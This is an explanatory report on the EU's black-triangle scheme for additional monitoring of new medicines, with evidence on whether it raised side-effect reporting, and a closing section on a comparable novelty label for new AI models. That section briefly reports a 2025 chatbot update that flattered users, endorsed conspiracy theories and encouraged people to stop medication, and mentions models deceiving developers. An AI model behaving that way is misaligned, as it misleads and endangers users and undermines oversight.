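# The EU black triangle for new medicines as a model for monitoring new AI models

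## How the black triangle works

The black triangle (▼) appears in the product information of certain medicines sold in the European Union. It marks a medicine under "additional monitoring", a legal status the EU has given since 2013 to new medicines and some others about which regulators know comparatively little. Next to the triangle, the company prints a standard sentence and a request that patients report any side effects. The symbol is part of pharmacovigilance, the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from authorised medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates this work with national regulators.

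Developers of artificial intelligence are in a similar position to drug companies, because they release new models to a very large number of users after far fewer people have tested them. A public mark like the black triangle could prompt users of new models to report problems. How far the idea carries over depends on exactly what the medicines scheme does.

### What trials leave unknown

The clinical trials a company must run before it may sell a medicine usually show whether the medicine works and what its common side effects are. They reveal much less about harms that are rare or slow to appear, or that mainly affect people unlike the participants, such as patients with other illnesses.

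Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for "orphan" medicines (which treat rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines. The yearly median across all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, as more approvals went to treatments for rare diseases or narrowly defined groups of patients.

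A treatment can carry a risk of harm even if nobody in a trial suffers that harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a formula for how large the risk could still be, which they credit to Hanley. Under this formula, known as the rule of three, if none of n patients has had the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30.

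The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each patient independently has a probability p of suffering the harm, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 3,000 trial participants suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the medicine, about a thousand of them could suffer that harm. At the medians above, this upper bound is roughly 1 in 600 for an ordinary medicine and 1 in 110 for an orphan one. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 participants, and only 46 of the 498 medicines had been tested in even 5,000 people. The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero.

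A trial can also detect only harm that appears during follow-up. Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, was approved in 2012 after trials in 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. It left the market in 2020 because of a link with skin cancer. More participants would have helped little without longer follow-up.

For medicines intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidance from 1994 recommends that at least 1,000 people receive the medicine before approval, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if 100 people are followed for a year and none has a particular late harm, that harm could still affect up to 3 in 100 patients. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 83 of 154 non-orphan medicines for chronic use met the six-month figure. The real share is probably higher, because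 the public assessments of another 57 contained no usable number.

The EU approves new medicines on limited evidence and keeps collecting more, because bigger and longer trials would make patients wait longer for treatments that mostly turn out to be acceptable.

### From a British custom to an EU law

British regulators had used an inverted black triangle for this purpose for many years. A health minister told the UK Parliament that the scheme was voluntary (Hansard, 2004). Regulators wanted health professionals to report every suspected reaction to a triangle medicine, but only serious ones for other medicines. A review had found the symbol missing from companies' material in about 9% of cases.

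The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set no fixed term for the triangle. According to the MHRA's *The Black Triangle Scheme (▼ or ▼*)* (2009), the agency usually reviewed a medicine two years after launch and kept the triangle until it considered the medicine's safety well established. It could put the triangle back on an old medicine that had gained a significantly new use, as it did when the blood-pressure drug losartan was approved for heart failure.

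The EU took up the idea after several medicines stayed on sale for years despite serious safety problems. Pharmafile's *EMA launches 'black triangle' post-marketing scheme* (2013) names Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator. A 2010 law created additional monitoring for new active substances and new biological medicines. A 2012 law extended it to medicines approved with certain obligations, although some member states had reservations.

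The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA committee that assesses the safety of medicines on the market, recommended an inverted equilateral triangle as the symbol in October 2012, after hearing from patients and health professionals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 198/2013* (2013) adopted it, with sides of at least 5 mm. EMA published the first list, of 105 medicines, in April 2013, and the triangle began to appear in patients' leaflets that autumn. The leaflets showed the symbol to patients, whereas the British symbol had appeared in prescribing guides and advertising, where mainly professionals saw it.

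### Which medicines carry it, and for how long

The criteria stand in Article 23 of the EU's medicines regulation, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1027/2012* (2012). The EU replaced its medicines law in 2026, but EMA built up the list under these rules:

| Ground for listing | Mandatory or optional | When EMA removes the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| New active substance: one that no medicine authorised in the EU contained on 1 January 2011 | Mandatory | Five years after the "Union reference date" |
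| New biological medicine: any other biological medicine authorised after 1 January 2011 | Mandatory | Five years after the "Union reference date" |
| Conditional authorisation | Mandatory | Once the company has met the conditions |
| Authorisation under exceptional circumstances | Mandatory | Once the company has met the conditions |
| Imposed post-authorisation safety study (PASS) | Mandatory | Once the company has met the conditions |
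| Stricter duties to record or monitor suspected side effects | Mandatory | Once the company has met the conditions |
| Certain other conditions on the authorisation, such as a further study of how well the medicine works | Optional: at the request of the Commission or a national regulator, after consulting PRAC | Once the company has met the conditions |

Biological medicines come from living sources, and the criterion includes biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines already in use. Regulators grant a conditional authorisation on incomplete data when patients have no good alternative, and the company must supply the rest later. They authorise a medicine under exceptional circumstances when full data may never be available, for instance because the disease is too rare. A PASS is a safety study that a company carries out after approval, in this case because a regulator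 has ordered it. No one had used the optional route by the end of 2016, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019).

Medicines stay on the list for very different lengths of time under the two exit rules. The cancer medicine Brukinsa was listed in December 2021 for its new active substance and came off in July 2026. EMA's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* gives the five-year limit as the reason. The five years run from the reference date rather than the date of listing, which may be why Brukinsa was listed for slightly less than five years. Atriance and Benlysta, listed since April 2013, were still on the list in July 2026 (EMA, *List of medicinal products under additional monitoring*, 2026). Atriance has an authorisation under exceptional circumstances, and Benlysta's maker has yet to deliver a study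 it was required to do. Where several grounds apply to one medicine, the five-year limit removes only those based on novelty.

The triangle therefore marks some older medicines as well as new ones. By December 2016 the list had grown to 2,099 medicines, 88% of them there because of an imposed study. The European Commission attributed this to studies imposed after EU safety reviews on whole groups of older products with the same active substance. When each such group was counted as a single entry, new active substances made up 63% of the list. EMA lists medicines by product, so one product can carry the triangle while another with the same active substance does not.

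### From approval to regulatory action

Canagliflozin, sold as Invokana, lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. It is an SGLT2 inhibitor, and the EU authorised the first drug in that class in 2012. Canagliflozin therefore counted as a new active substance, and the law required EMA to list it.

The trials had produced too few cases to settle whether canagliflozin raises the risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that usually develops when insulin runs too low. EMA's *Assessment report* (2016) gives the company's figures up to July 2012: six serious cases of ketoacidosis or related events among 6,177 participants on canagliflozin, and one among 3,262 on other treatments.

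EMA keeps a public list of medicines under additional monitoring and updates it every month. Each entry gives the reason for the medicine's inclusion and links to its product information. For each listed medicine, the company adds the triangle to the patient's leaflet and to the "summary of product characteristics" for health professionals, but not to the box. The sentence "This medicinal product is subject to additional monitoring" follows the triangle. The leaflet then explains that monitoring helps to identify new safety information quickly and that patients can help by reporting side effects, and it tells them how to do so.

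A patient who suspects a side effect may tell a doctor or report it directly to the national regulator, and nobody has to prove that the medicine caused it. The report then goes into EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected side effects. Reports about triangle medicines go through the same channel as other reports, and 60% of member states do not specifically identify them, according to a survey that the European Commission cites.

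On 19 May 2015 EMA searched EudraVigilance for reports of ketoacidosis in patients taking canagliflozin or either of two related substances. It found 102 serious cases in people with type 2 diabetes that suggested a causal link. These cases were a safety signal, meaning information about a possible new or changed risk that needs investigation.

The count alone could not have shown that the medicines raised the risk. EMA put worldwide exposure to the three substances at nearly 1.19 million patient-years (a patient-year is one person taking a medicine for a year). Dividing the 102 cases by that figure gives about 0.09 per 1,000 patient-years, well below the 0.5 that EMA quotes as the ordinary rate of hospital admissions for ketoacidosis in type 2 diabetes. People report only some cases, so a rate based on reports will usually be too low. EMA's assessors relied instead on the details of the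 cases. The illness had begun at a plausible interval after patients started treatment. In a number of reports, blood sugar was only moderately raised, which is unusual in ketoacidosis and could lead a doctor to miss the diagnosis.

On 10 June 2015 the European Commission asked PRAC to review the three substances and recommend whether the EU should maintain, vary, suspend or revoke their authorisations. A letter alerting health professionals went out in July, during the review. PRAC completed its assessment in February 2016. EMA's main scientific committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, confirmed the recommendations and sent them to the Commission for a legally binding decision. The medicines stayed on sale because their benefits in type 2 diabetes still outweighed the risks. EMA's advice to doctors included interrupting treatment in patients having major surgery or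 in hospital with a serious illness.

The British notice *SGLT2 inhibitors updated advice on the risk of diabetic ketoacidosis* reports that the review classed ketoacidosis as a rare side effect, affecting between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients. By the rule of three, researchers would need between 3,000 and 30,000 people on the medicine to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Between April 2013 and December 2016, PRAC assessed 58 signals that concerned only substances in triangle medicines. Four led to a full safety review, and 38% ended in a change to the product information. Every step after the patient's report is the same for a medicine without a triangle. The scheme only adds a prompt to report, and it is uncertain whether that prompt has increased reporting.

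### Warnings, imposed studies and the Japanese alternative

The black triangle indicates that regulators have less information than usual about a medicine, whereas a warning, such as the advice on ketoacidosis, tells patients about a risk that regulators have identified. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Medicines under additional monitoring* (2013), in a version updated in November 2026, stresses that the symbol does not mean a medicine is unsafe, and MHRA's *Black Triangle (▼) medicines part of an EU-wide scheme* (2013) told British doctors to explain this to their patients. The triangle adds no restrictions on use, so doctors may prescribe the medicine and patients may take it as its authorisation allows.

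Being subject to an imposed study puts a medicine on the list, but the study and the triangle gather safety information differently. In a PASS, the company investigates a particular safety question, and regulators can enforce that obligation. The triangle yields only the reports that patients and professionals choose to send in. PRAC itself noted that linking the two is awkward, because regulators impose a study when spontaneous reports (those not prompted by a study) are not enough to resolve a concern, and the triangle then prompts more spontaneous reports.

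Japan relies on drug companies to ask hospitals and clinics for reports of adverse reactions. Its scheme, Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance, covers roughly the first six months after a new drug's launch. *Implementation Method, etc. of Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance for Prescription Drugs* (2022), a notification from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, sets out the procedure. Before delivering the drug, company representatives meet staff at each hospital or clinic, in person or online, explain that the drug is under early vigilance and ask for prompt reports of serious reactions. They repeat the request about every two weeks for two months, then about once a month. Within two months after the period ends, the company sends the regulator a report with the number of serious reactions of each type and an estimate of how many patients received the drug.

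The MHLW's *Questions and Answers (Qs and As) on Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance* (2022) says that the Japanese scheme is not a study of individual patients. The company must still report any serious suspected reaction it learns of through the scheme within 15 days, even one that the drug's existing precautions already mention. Doctors in Japan get repeated personal reminders for six months, while the printed request in an EU leaflet stays in place for five years or more. The Japanese scheme also produces an estimate of exposure and a count of reactions, but its requests go to hospitals and clinics, while the EU's also reaches patients.

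## Whether the label increased reporting of side effects

The black triangle is meant to get people to report more side effects. The most direct test is whether EudraVigilance received more reports about a medicine after it was added to the list. Researchers, most of them at EMA, ran that test on eleven active substances. Reporting rose gradually for two, fell for three and showed no clear change for the other six.

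### Reports before and after listing

Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, compared side effect reports from the twelve months before each medicine joined the list with those from the twelve months after. From the December 2015 list, they kept the 79 active substances that had been in use for at least a year before listing. They then dropped 68 that had fewer than ten reports a month from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), which left eleven.

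The study included only medicines that had been in use for a year before they received the triangle, which excluded most of the medicines the scheme exists for. A new medicine approved since 2013 carries the triangle from its first day on sale, so nobody can observe how often people would have reported its side effects without the label. The five new medicines in the study were already in use when the scheme began and joined the first list in April 2013. The other six were on the list because regulators had imposed a safety study (PASS).

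Segec and colleagues had to adjust for exposure, because the number of people taking a medicine can change quickly. For most medicines, they took patient-years from the safety updates that companies periodically send to regulators. These updates cover from six months to several years, so they spread the totals over time and smoothed them. For imatinib and valproic acid, they used drug consumption data from six countries that together have about 30% of the EU's population.

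Segec and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and tests whether later months depart from it. Reporting can jump as soon as a medicine is listed, or it can start to rise or fall faster than before. They chose the immediate jump in advance as their main measure. The table gives their estimates, converted to percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

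| Medicine | Ground for listing | Immediate jump | Change in monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boceprevir | New substance | −41% (−77 to +55) | **+10% (+3 to +18)** |
| Telaprevir | New substance | −15% (−65 to +106) | +2% (−4 to +9) |
| Vemurafenib | New substance | −10% (−62 to +111) | −4% (−11 to +2) |
| Fingolimod | New substance and imposed study | +14% (−26 to +75) | −3% (−6 to 0) |
| Denosumab (Xgeva) | New biological medicine | −27% (−70 to +77) | **+13% (+4 to +22)** |
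| Imatinib | Imposed study | −22% (−58 to +42) | +3% (−1 to +8) |
| Lenalidomide | Imposed study | +54% (−29 to +253) | +3% (−2 to +10) |
| Natalizumab | Imposed study | −4% (−51 to +87) | **−5% (−10 to −1)** |
| Rivaroxaban | Imposed study | +30% (−8 to +85) | **−5% (−8 to −3)** |
| Valproic acid | Imposed study | −9% (−50 to +67) | +1% (−3 to +6) |
| Varenicline | Imposed study | −4% (−58 to +123) | **−16% (−21 to −10)** |
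| Denosumab (Prolia) | Not listed | +43% (−38 to +228) | 0% (−6 to +7) |

No medicine showed a statistically significant jump in reporting. The significant results, in bold, are all changes in trend, with rises for two of the five new medicines and falls for three of the six with an imposed study.

A monthly change in trend compounds. If reports about boceprevir, a hepatitis C medicine, grew 10% a month faster than before, then after a year they would be at 1.10¹², or about 3.1 times the level the old trend predicted. Given the interval around that estimate, the data are consistent with anything from about 1.4 times (1.03¹²) to 7.3 times (1.18¹²). For Xgeva, which protects the bones of cancer patients, the figure is 4.3, with a range of 1.6 to 10.9. Segec and colleagues call the increases modest, but a threefold rise is not modest. However, these figures leave out the immediate change at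 listing. For boceprevir, the best estimate of that change was a 41% drop, which lowers the total after a year to about 1.9 times the predicted level.

The study's best evidence that the triangle increased reporting comes from comparing Xgeva with Prolia, the only control for any medicine in the study. Both contain the active substance denosumab, but Prolia treats osteoporosis and did not receive the triangle. If news about denosumab had caused the rise in reports about Xgeva, reports about Prolia should have risen too, but they did not.

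Xgeva and Prolia are given to different patients, which weakens the comparison. A change in reporting habits only among cancer specialists would have produced the same pattern. Reports about vemurafenib, a melanoma medicine that was added to the list in the same month, did not rise. This is evidence against a general change in reporting in cancer care, but also against a consistent effect of the triangle.

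The falls are harder to attribute to the triangle. At −16% a month, reports about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, would end the year at about an eighth of the predicted level. Segec and colleagues point out that regulators often impose a study after a safety concern emerges. Media coverage may cause a temporary burst of reports, and doctors may stop giving the medicine to the patients most at risk. The researchers had no data on such events, which could also explain the two rises.

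### Who notices the triangle and what they make of it

EMA also surveyed people directly, through an online questionnaire that was open for five weeks in September and October 2017. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* (Januskiene, Segec and colleagues, 2020) analyses the 2,918 responses, of which 1,533 came from health professionals (more than half of them pharmacists) and 1,385 from patients, carers and members of the public. Respondents chose to take part, and many heard of the survey through patients' organisations or professional networks, so they probably knew more about medicines than most people. Nearly half of the responses came from Portugal, Germany and Italy.

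88% of respondents said they would definitely or probably report a side effect of a medicine with a black triangle, and the same share said so about a new medicine. The answers therefore give no sign that the symbol makes people more willing to report than knowing that a medicine is new, although the symbol may be how they find that out. People also tend to overstate their good intentions in surveys.

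The figures for actual reporting are much lower. Of the 2,230 respondents who had experienced a side effect or seen one in a patient, 1,668 had reported at least one, but only 227 had done so for a triangle medicine. About 84 of those 227 (37%) said the triangle had influenced their decision. Some of the 84 would presumably have reported anyway. If none of them would have, the triangle would have raised the number of people reporting for these medicines from 143 to 227, an increase of 59%, which is roughly the largest effect these answers could support.

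About half of the respondents (51%) had seen the triangle and its sentence before, including 83% of pharmacists but 30% of patients, many of whom may never have taken a triangle medicine. The survey also asked what the symbol means, and at least two assessors classified each answer. They judged 36% of all responses correct and 20% wrong, while a quarter of respondents left the question blank. Pharmacists answered correctly most often (45%), followed by doctors (35%), members of the public (30%), patients (29%) and nurses (27%).

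The most common mistake was to think the triangle meant that a medicine was dangerous or lacked safety data. Some respondents thought the medicine was toxic or had reached the market without clinical trials. UK respondents did no better than average, although UK regulators had used a black triangle for many years. Of these respondents, 37% interpreted the symbol correctly and 23% incorrectly.

Two other surveys cited by the European Commission also found low awareness outside pharmacies. In 2016 EURORDIS, an alliance of rare-disease patients' organisations, asked patients about the leaflet of one of their own medicines, and 20% said they had seen a black triangle. In an Irish survey of health professionals about biological medicines, 94% of pharmacists and 73% of doctors and nurses knew of additional monitoring. Among those who did, 88% of the pharmacists but only 30% of the doctors and nurses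 knew the symbol, which is about 83% of all the pharmacists and 22% of all the doctors and nurses.

Januskiene and colleagues also asked why people had not reported a side effect. The main reasons were that it was already known (35% of answers), that it was not serious (18%) and that the medicine might not have caused it (15%). The sentence next to the triangle asks for any side effects, so a reader who understood it would have less reason to leave a known or minor one unreported. The leaflet cannot remove some other obstacles. Of the 74 patients and members of the public who gave a reason of their own, 44 said a doctor did not believe them or refused to report the side effect.

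### No effect shown, or no effect

The time series did not show that the triangle generally increases reporting, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect. For nine of the eleven listed medicines, the interval for the immediate jump includes a rise of 59%, the figure from the EMA survey. Monthly counts of reports were low, and each medicine had only 24 months of data.

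The study may also have ended too early. Seven of the eleven medicines joined the list in April 2013, but the triangle began to appear in patients' leaflets only that autumn, and companies do not relabel packs they have already shipped. So several of the twelve "after" months passed before most patients could have seen the symbol. If new leaflets spread slowly, reports would rise gradually rather than jump. That would fit the results for boceprevir and Xgeva, but not those for the other three new medicines.

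EMA and the national regulators doubted that a larger sample and a longer follow-up would settle the question, because so many other things affect reporting. Segec and colleagues suggested two designs that might help. One is to introduce a scheme in different regions at different times, so that the regions still waiting serve as controls. The other is to measure reporting when a medicine loses its triangle. Medicines listed only because they are new come off the list after five years whatever their safety record, so the timing does not depend on a safety scare, as the timing of an imposed study often does. A fall in reporting after removal would therefore be better evidence of the triangle's effect than a rise after listing, although old leaflets still in circulation would make the change harder to detect.

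### Signals, costs and an overgrown list

Extra reports are useful if they help regulators find harms sooner. The European Commission's 2019 review of the scheme compared the outcomes of safety signals for medicines with and without the triangle. Of the 269 signals that PRAC assessed up to December 2016, 7% of those concerning only triangle medicines led to full safety reviews, against 1% of those for medicines without the triangle, but the numbers were small, at four reviews and two. Signals for triangle medicines led to changes in the product information less often (38% against 49%). EMA concluded that the outcomes were similar. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because new medicines are more likely to have undiscovered side effects whether or not they carry a symbol.

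The scheme seems to have created little extra work for regulators. Of 26 national regulators that answered an EMA survey, 20 reported extra work, and the few that estimated the amount put it between 0.02 and one full-time post. In 2013, 25 of them publicized the symbol, but between 2014 and 2017 an average of only eight a year did anything new to publicize it.

The triangle could do more serious harm if it frightened patients away from medicines they need. One national regulator saw indications that some patients avoid triangle medicines. Nobody in the Commission's review measured how often this happens, but it would be a natural result of reading the symbol as a warning, as many survey respondents did.

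Much of the criticism from regulators concerned the listing of medicines because of imposed studies. This was the reason for listing about 8% of the medicines on the first list but 88% of the 2,099 listed by December 2016. Most of the growth came from 13 annexes, which held 1,798 medicines, compared with 301 on the main list. Each annex covered products with one active substance that the EU had reviewed. Different companies may sell the same old substance under many names across the EU, so each review added about 138 products on average.

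Some national regulators told PRAC that patients noticed when only some products with the same substance carried the triangle, and took the unmarked ones to be safer. PRAC feared that this could undermine confidence in pharmacovigilance as a whole. It suggested listing whole substances instead of individual products or, if that caused other problems, no longer treating an imposed study as a reason to list a medicine. The time series gives some support to the second option, because reporting did not significantly increase for any of the six medicines listed for that reason.

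*Regulation (EC) No 726/2004*, which contains the listing rules, required the Commission to report on the scheme by June 2018. The Commission published its report in November 2019 and could not conclude from the evidence whether the triangle affected the reporting or detection of side effects. It asked regulators to keep promoting reporting and to collect more data, particularly on studies that companies were required to run and on products with the same active substance. It saw no need to change the law immediately and left the matter to a future review.

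### The triangle under the 2026 reform

The EU has since rewritten its medicines law. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European organisation for research on children's medicines. The EU published the two new acts, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649, on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, so the present rules on the triangle should continue for about two more years.

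It is not yet clear whether the scheme will continue after that. In a compromise text from February, the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the chapter on pharmacovigilance has no article on a list of medicines under additional monitoring. An annex that matches the old regulation's articles with the new ones includes the old Articles 22 and 24 but leaves out Article 23, which set up the list. The Commission's health department told companies in March that the content of the reform was final, apart from details such as legal references (DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026)).

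These omissions suggest that legislators may have dropped the scheme, but they do not prove that they did. The Council had marked the annex "to be updated", and it published an almost final version of the reform in September, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws*. The old rules on the symbol were also split between a regulation and a directive, so the new directive could contain its own provisions. Confirming that the scheme has ended would require the published acts or an official statement.

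Patients will be able to report side effects in either case. The Council of the EU's February text keeps EudraVigilance, the standard online reporting forms and PRAC's assessment of signals. It also introduces a different notice for medicines developed in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised arrangement for products whose scientific or technical nature prevents them from meeting the usual requirements. The leaflet must state that the medicine comes from a sandbox for as long as the sandbox lasts, but the provision does not require it to include a special request to report side effects.

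## What an equivalent for new AI models would consist of

A novelty label would publicly mark an AI model as new, with a request that users report problems for a set period. The EU added the black triangle to a system that already had a reporting channel, a shared database and regulators who could order changes. General-purpose AI models have much less of this, so a novelty label would also require building the missing parts, which would be harder than designing the mark.

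### Six parts and an imagined release

The table divides a novelty label into six parts. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example, in which a company uses a new model to run a chatbot that handles 30 million conversations a week.

| Part | What it settles | The imagined chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which releases get the label | Newly trained models, and updates that retrain a model already in use |
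| Display | Who sees it | Every user, as a symbol next to the model's name with a one-sentence request to report problems |
| Reporters | Who may report | Users and anyone else affected, such as a user's relatives or doctor |
| Recipient | Who receives and pools the reports | A public agency, which shares them with the company and gets weekly usage figures in return |
| Power to act | Who can respond | The company can correct or withdraw the model, and the agency can order it to |
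| End | When the label comes off | After six months, unless the agency is still investigating a problem |

The trigger for the label is difficult to define because companies keep changing models that people already use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the chatbot was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). A label reserved for models with a new name would have missed this case. A label for updates that change a model's behaviour in the company's own tests might also have missed it, because OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release. Labelling every retrained model would catch such cases, but if a company retrained its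 model every few weeks, the label would never come off and users would probably stop noticing it.

The label could help the agency notice rare failures that testing missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model gives dangerous advice about medication in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, or 300 times a week. Testers who held 10,000 realistic conversations before release would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. If 1% of the affected users report the advice, the agency receives three reports a week. If the label triples that share, the agency receives nine, and a cluster of similar reports becomes easier to spot. The tripling is an assumption, and studies of the black triangle do not show that a label has so large an effect.

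A label that increased reporting would also make it harder to compare new models with older ones. Dai and colleagues describe how officials using the US vaccine reporting system look for events that people report more often than the baseline. If a label tripled reporting, a new model as safe as its predecessor would draw three times as many reports. The agency would have to compare the new model with earlier models during their own labelled periods. It could also check whether one kind of problem made up an unusually large share of the reports.

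Japan's early vigilance period for new drugs lasts about six months, but some harms may take longer to appear. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill can develop over months of use. Monitoring for those harms would need to continue after the label is removed.

### Proposals for reporting AI harm

No one appears to have developed a proposal for an AI black triangle, under that name or another. Several researchers have borrowed from pharmacovigilance more broadly, and their proposals contain some of the six parts.

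*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) adapts five practices from drug safety to AI in healthcare: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terminology, tests of causality and the publication of known harms. The term "algorithmovigilance" comes from a 2021 article by Embi. Under the 2024 proposal, patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers and others could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". A report would include the version of the system, the other software involved and the events that led up to the error. Investigators would then try to reproduce the error, much as a doctor may stop a drug and give it again to see whether a reaction returns.

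The proposal by Balendran and colleagues covers who reports and, less firmly, who receives the reports. They suggest public software platforms for ordinary reports and private databases for sensitive ones. They also want each system to come with a document listing its known harms by seriousness and frequency. MIT EECS's *3 Questions* describes a similar suggestion, made in 2024 by Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University, for "responsible-use" labels modeled on US prescription drug labels. Both ideas would inform users of a system's known risks, whereas a novelty label would alert them that some risks may still be unknown. Neither includes a request for more reports because a system is new.

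Dai and colleagues describe something closer to a scheme for chatbots, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with a particular system, and an administrator pools the reports and acts on patterns in them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body such as a government. In their speculative ChatGPT example, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from users, notices that its newest model is dangerously sycophantic (too eager to agree with and flatter people) and returns to the previous version. The scheme establishes who reports, who receives the reports and who can act on them, but it would cover old and new models alike, and nothing would tell users that a model is new.

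Dai and colleagues want a dedicated channel mainly because social media reveals only some kinds of failure. Complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy spread quickly because it affected many people and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Developers may never learn from social media about a fault that affects a small group or is dull to read about. Public incident databases do not solve this problem, according to Dai and colleagues, because they mostly collect news events involving any AI system, which provide little evidence of how one model behaves across many conversations.

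Two policy proposals from 2025 deal with the same parts. In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, Gailmard and colleagues drew design principles from reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote at the governor's request, recommended requiring developers to report adverse events and letting users report them voluntarily. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds a reason for having a regulator run the channel: the company that deploys a model may itself need watching. The imagined agency in the table follows that reasoning, although a company that receives reports directly can respond faster. Sending each report to both the regulator and the company would avoid the choice.

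Other proposals would increase scrutiny when signs of harm appear. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts types of harm into phases, such as rare emergence and rapid expansion, and suggests that regulators supervise more closely when a type of harm moves into a worse phase. Williams and Scurrell want independent bodies to monitor how deployed models behave with different age groups. For example, longer sessions might be harmless for adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. The monitors would send their findings to the companies, sector regulators and national cybersecurity bodies.

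Both approaches have an advantage over a novelty label because they can detect a problem in a model of any age. But they require some evidence of harm before scrutiny increases, while a label would apply from the first day, when such evidence is scarcest.

### Extra scrutiny for new medical AI

Medical regulators already have something closer to a novelty trigger. *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* describes a rule of the Eurasian Economic Commission, the executive body of a trade bloc that includes Russia. The rule requires yearly monitoring of the highest-risk medical devices, a class that includes AI software, for three years after registration, even if no problems have been found. Like the black triangle, it applies to products because they are new and ends after a set period, but it makes monitoring a formal duty instead of relying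 on a mark that prompts users to report.

The closest official proposal comes from Britain. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA a year earlier recommended "staged authorisations" for new AI models in healthcare. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens these to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A new model would be used under close supervision at first and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early use could take place at healthcare providers that have shown they are ready. The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

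The British plan would supply most of the six parts for medical AI. Models would get a special status because they are new and lose it when they receive fuller authorisation. Patients and professionals can already report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, which the commission wants to improve. The MHRA would also gain stronger powers to enforce its rules, and patients would be told when AI plays a part in their care. The published summaries do not mention a mark telling patients or doctors that a particular model is new and that the regulator especially wants their reports. The commission's version of an L-plate is mainly a limit on how hospitals and surgeries may use a model, rather than a sign that everyone can see, like the L-plate on a car.

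Experience with Yellow Card suggests that a visible request for reports could be useful. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) records that the agency was receiving few incident reports about AI medical devices. Workshop participants thought that the devices might be performing well, that people might not know what to report or how, and that healthcare staff might not realise Yellow Card accepts reports about AI. The MHRA has asked family doctors to report all suspected inaccuracies in the AI tools they use, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. A label could repeat that request while someone is using the tool.

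However, some participants in the MHRA workshop feared that asking for reports of every wrong result would overwhelm the system, since doctors and AI tools often disagree. One suggestion was to have two thresholds, a low one that leads to closer monitoring and a higher one that leads to intervention. A general chatbot would produce far more disagreements than a hospital scanner, so the agency in the imagined scheme would need a way to group similar reports before people read them.

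### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU and California already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's rules are in the AI Act (2024) and, in more detail, in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show they comply with the Act. California's are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026.

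| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | "Frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Injury or death from stolen or altered models or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
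| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
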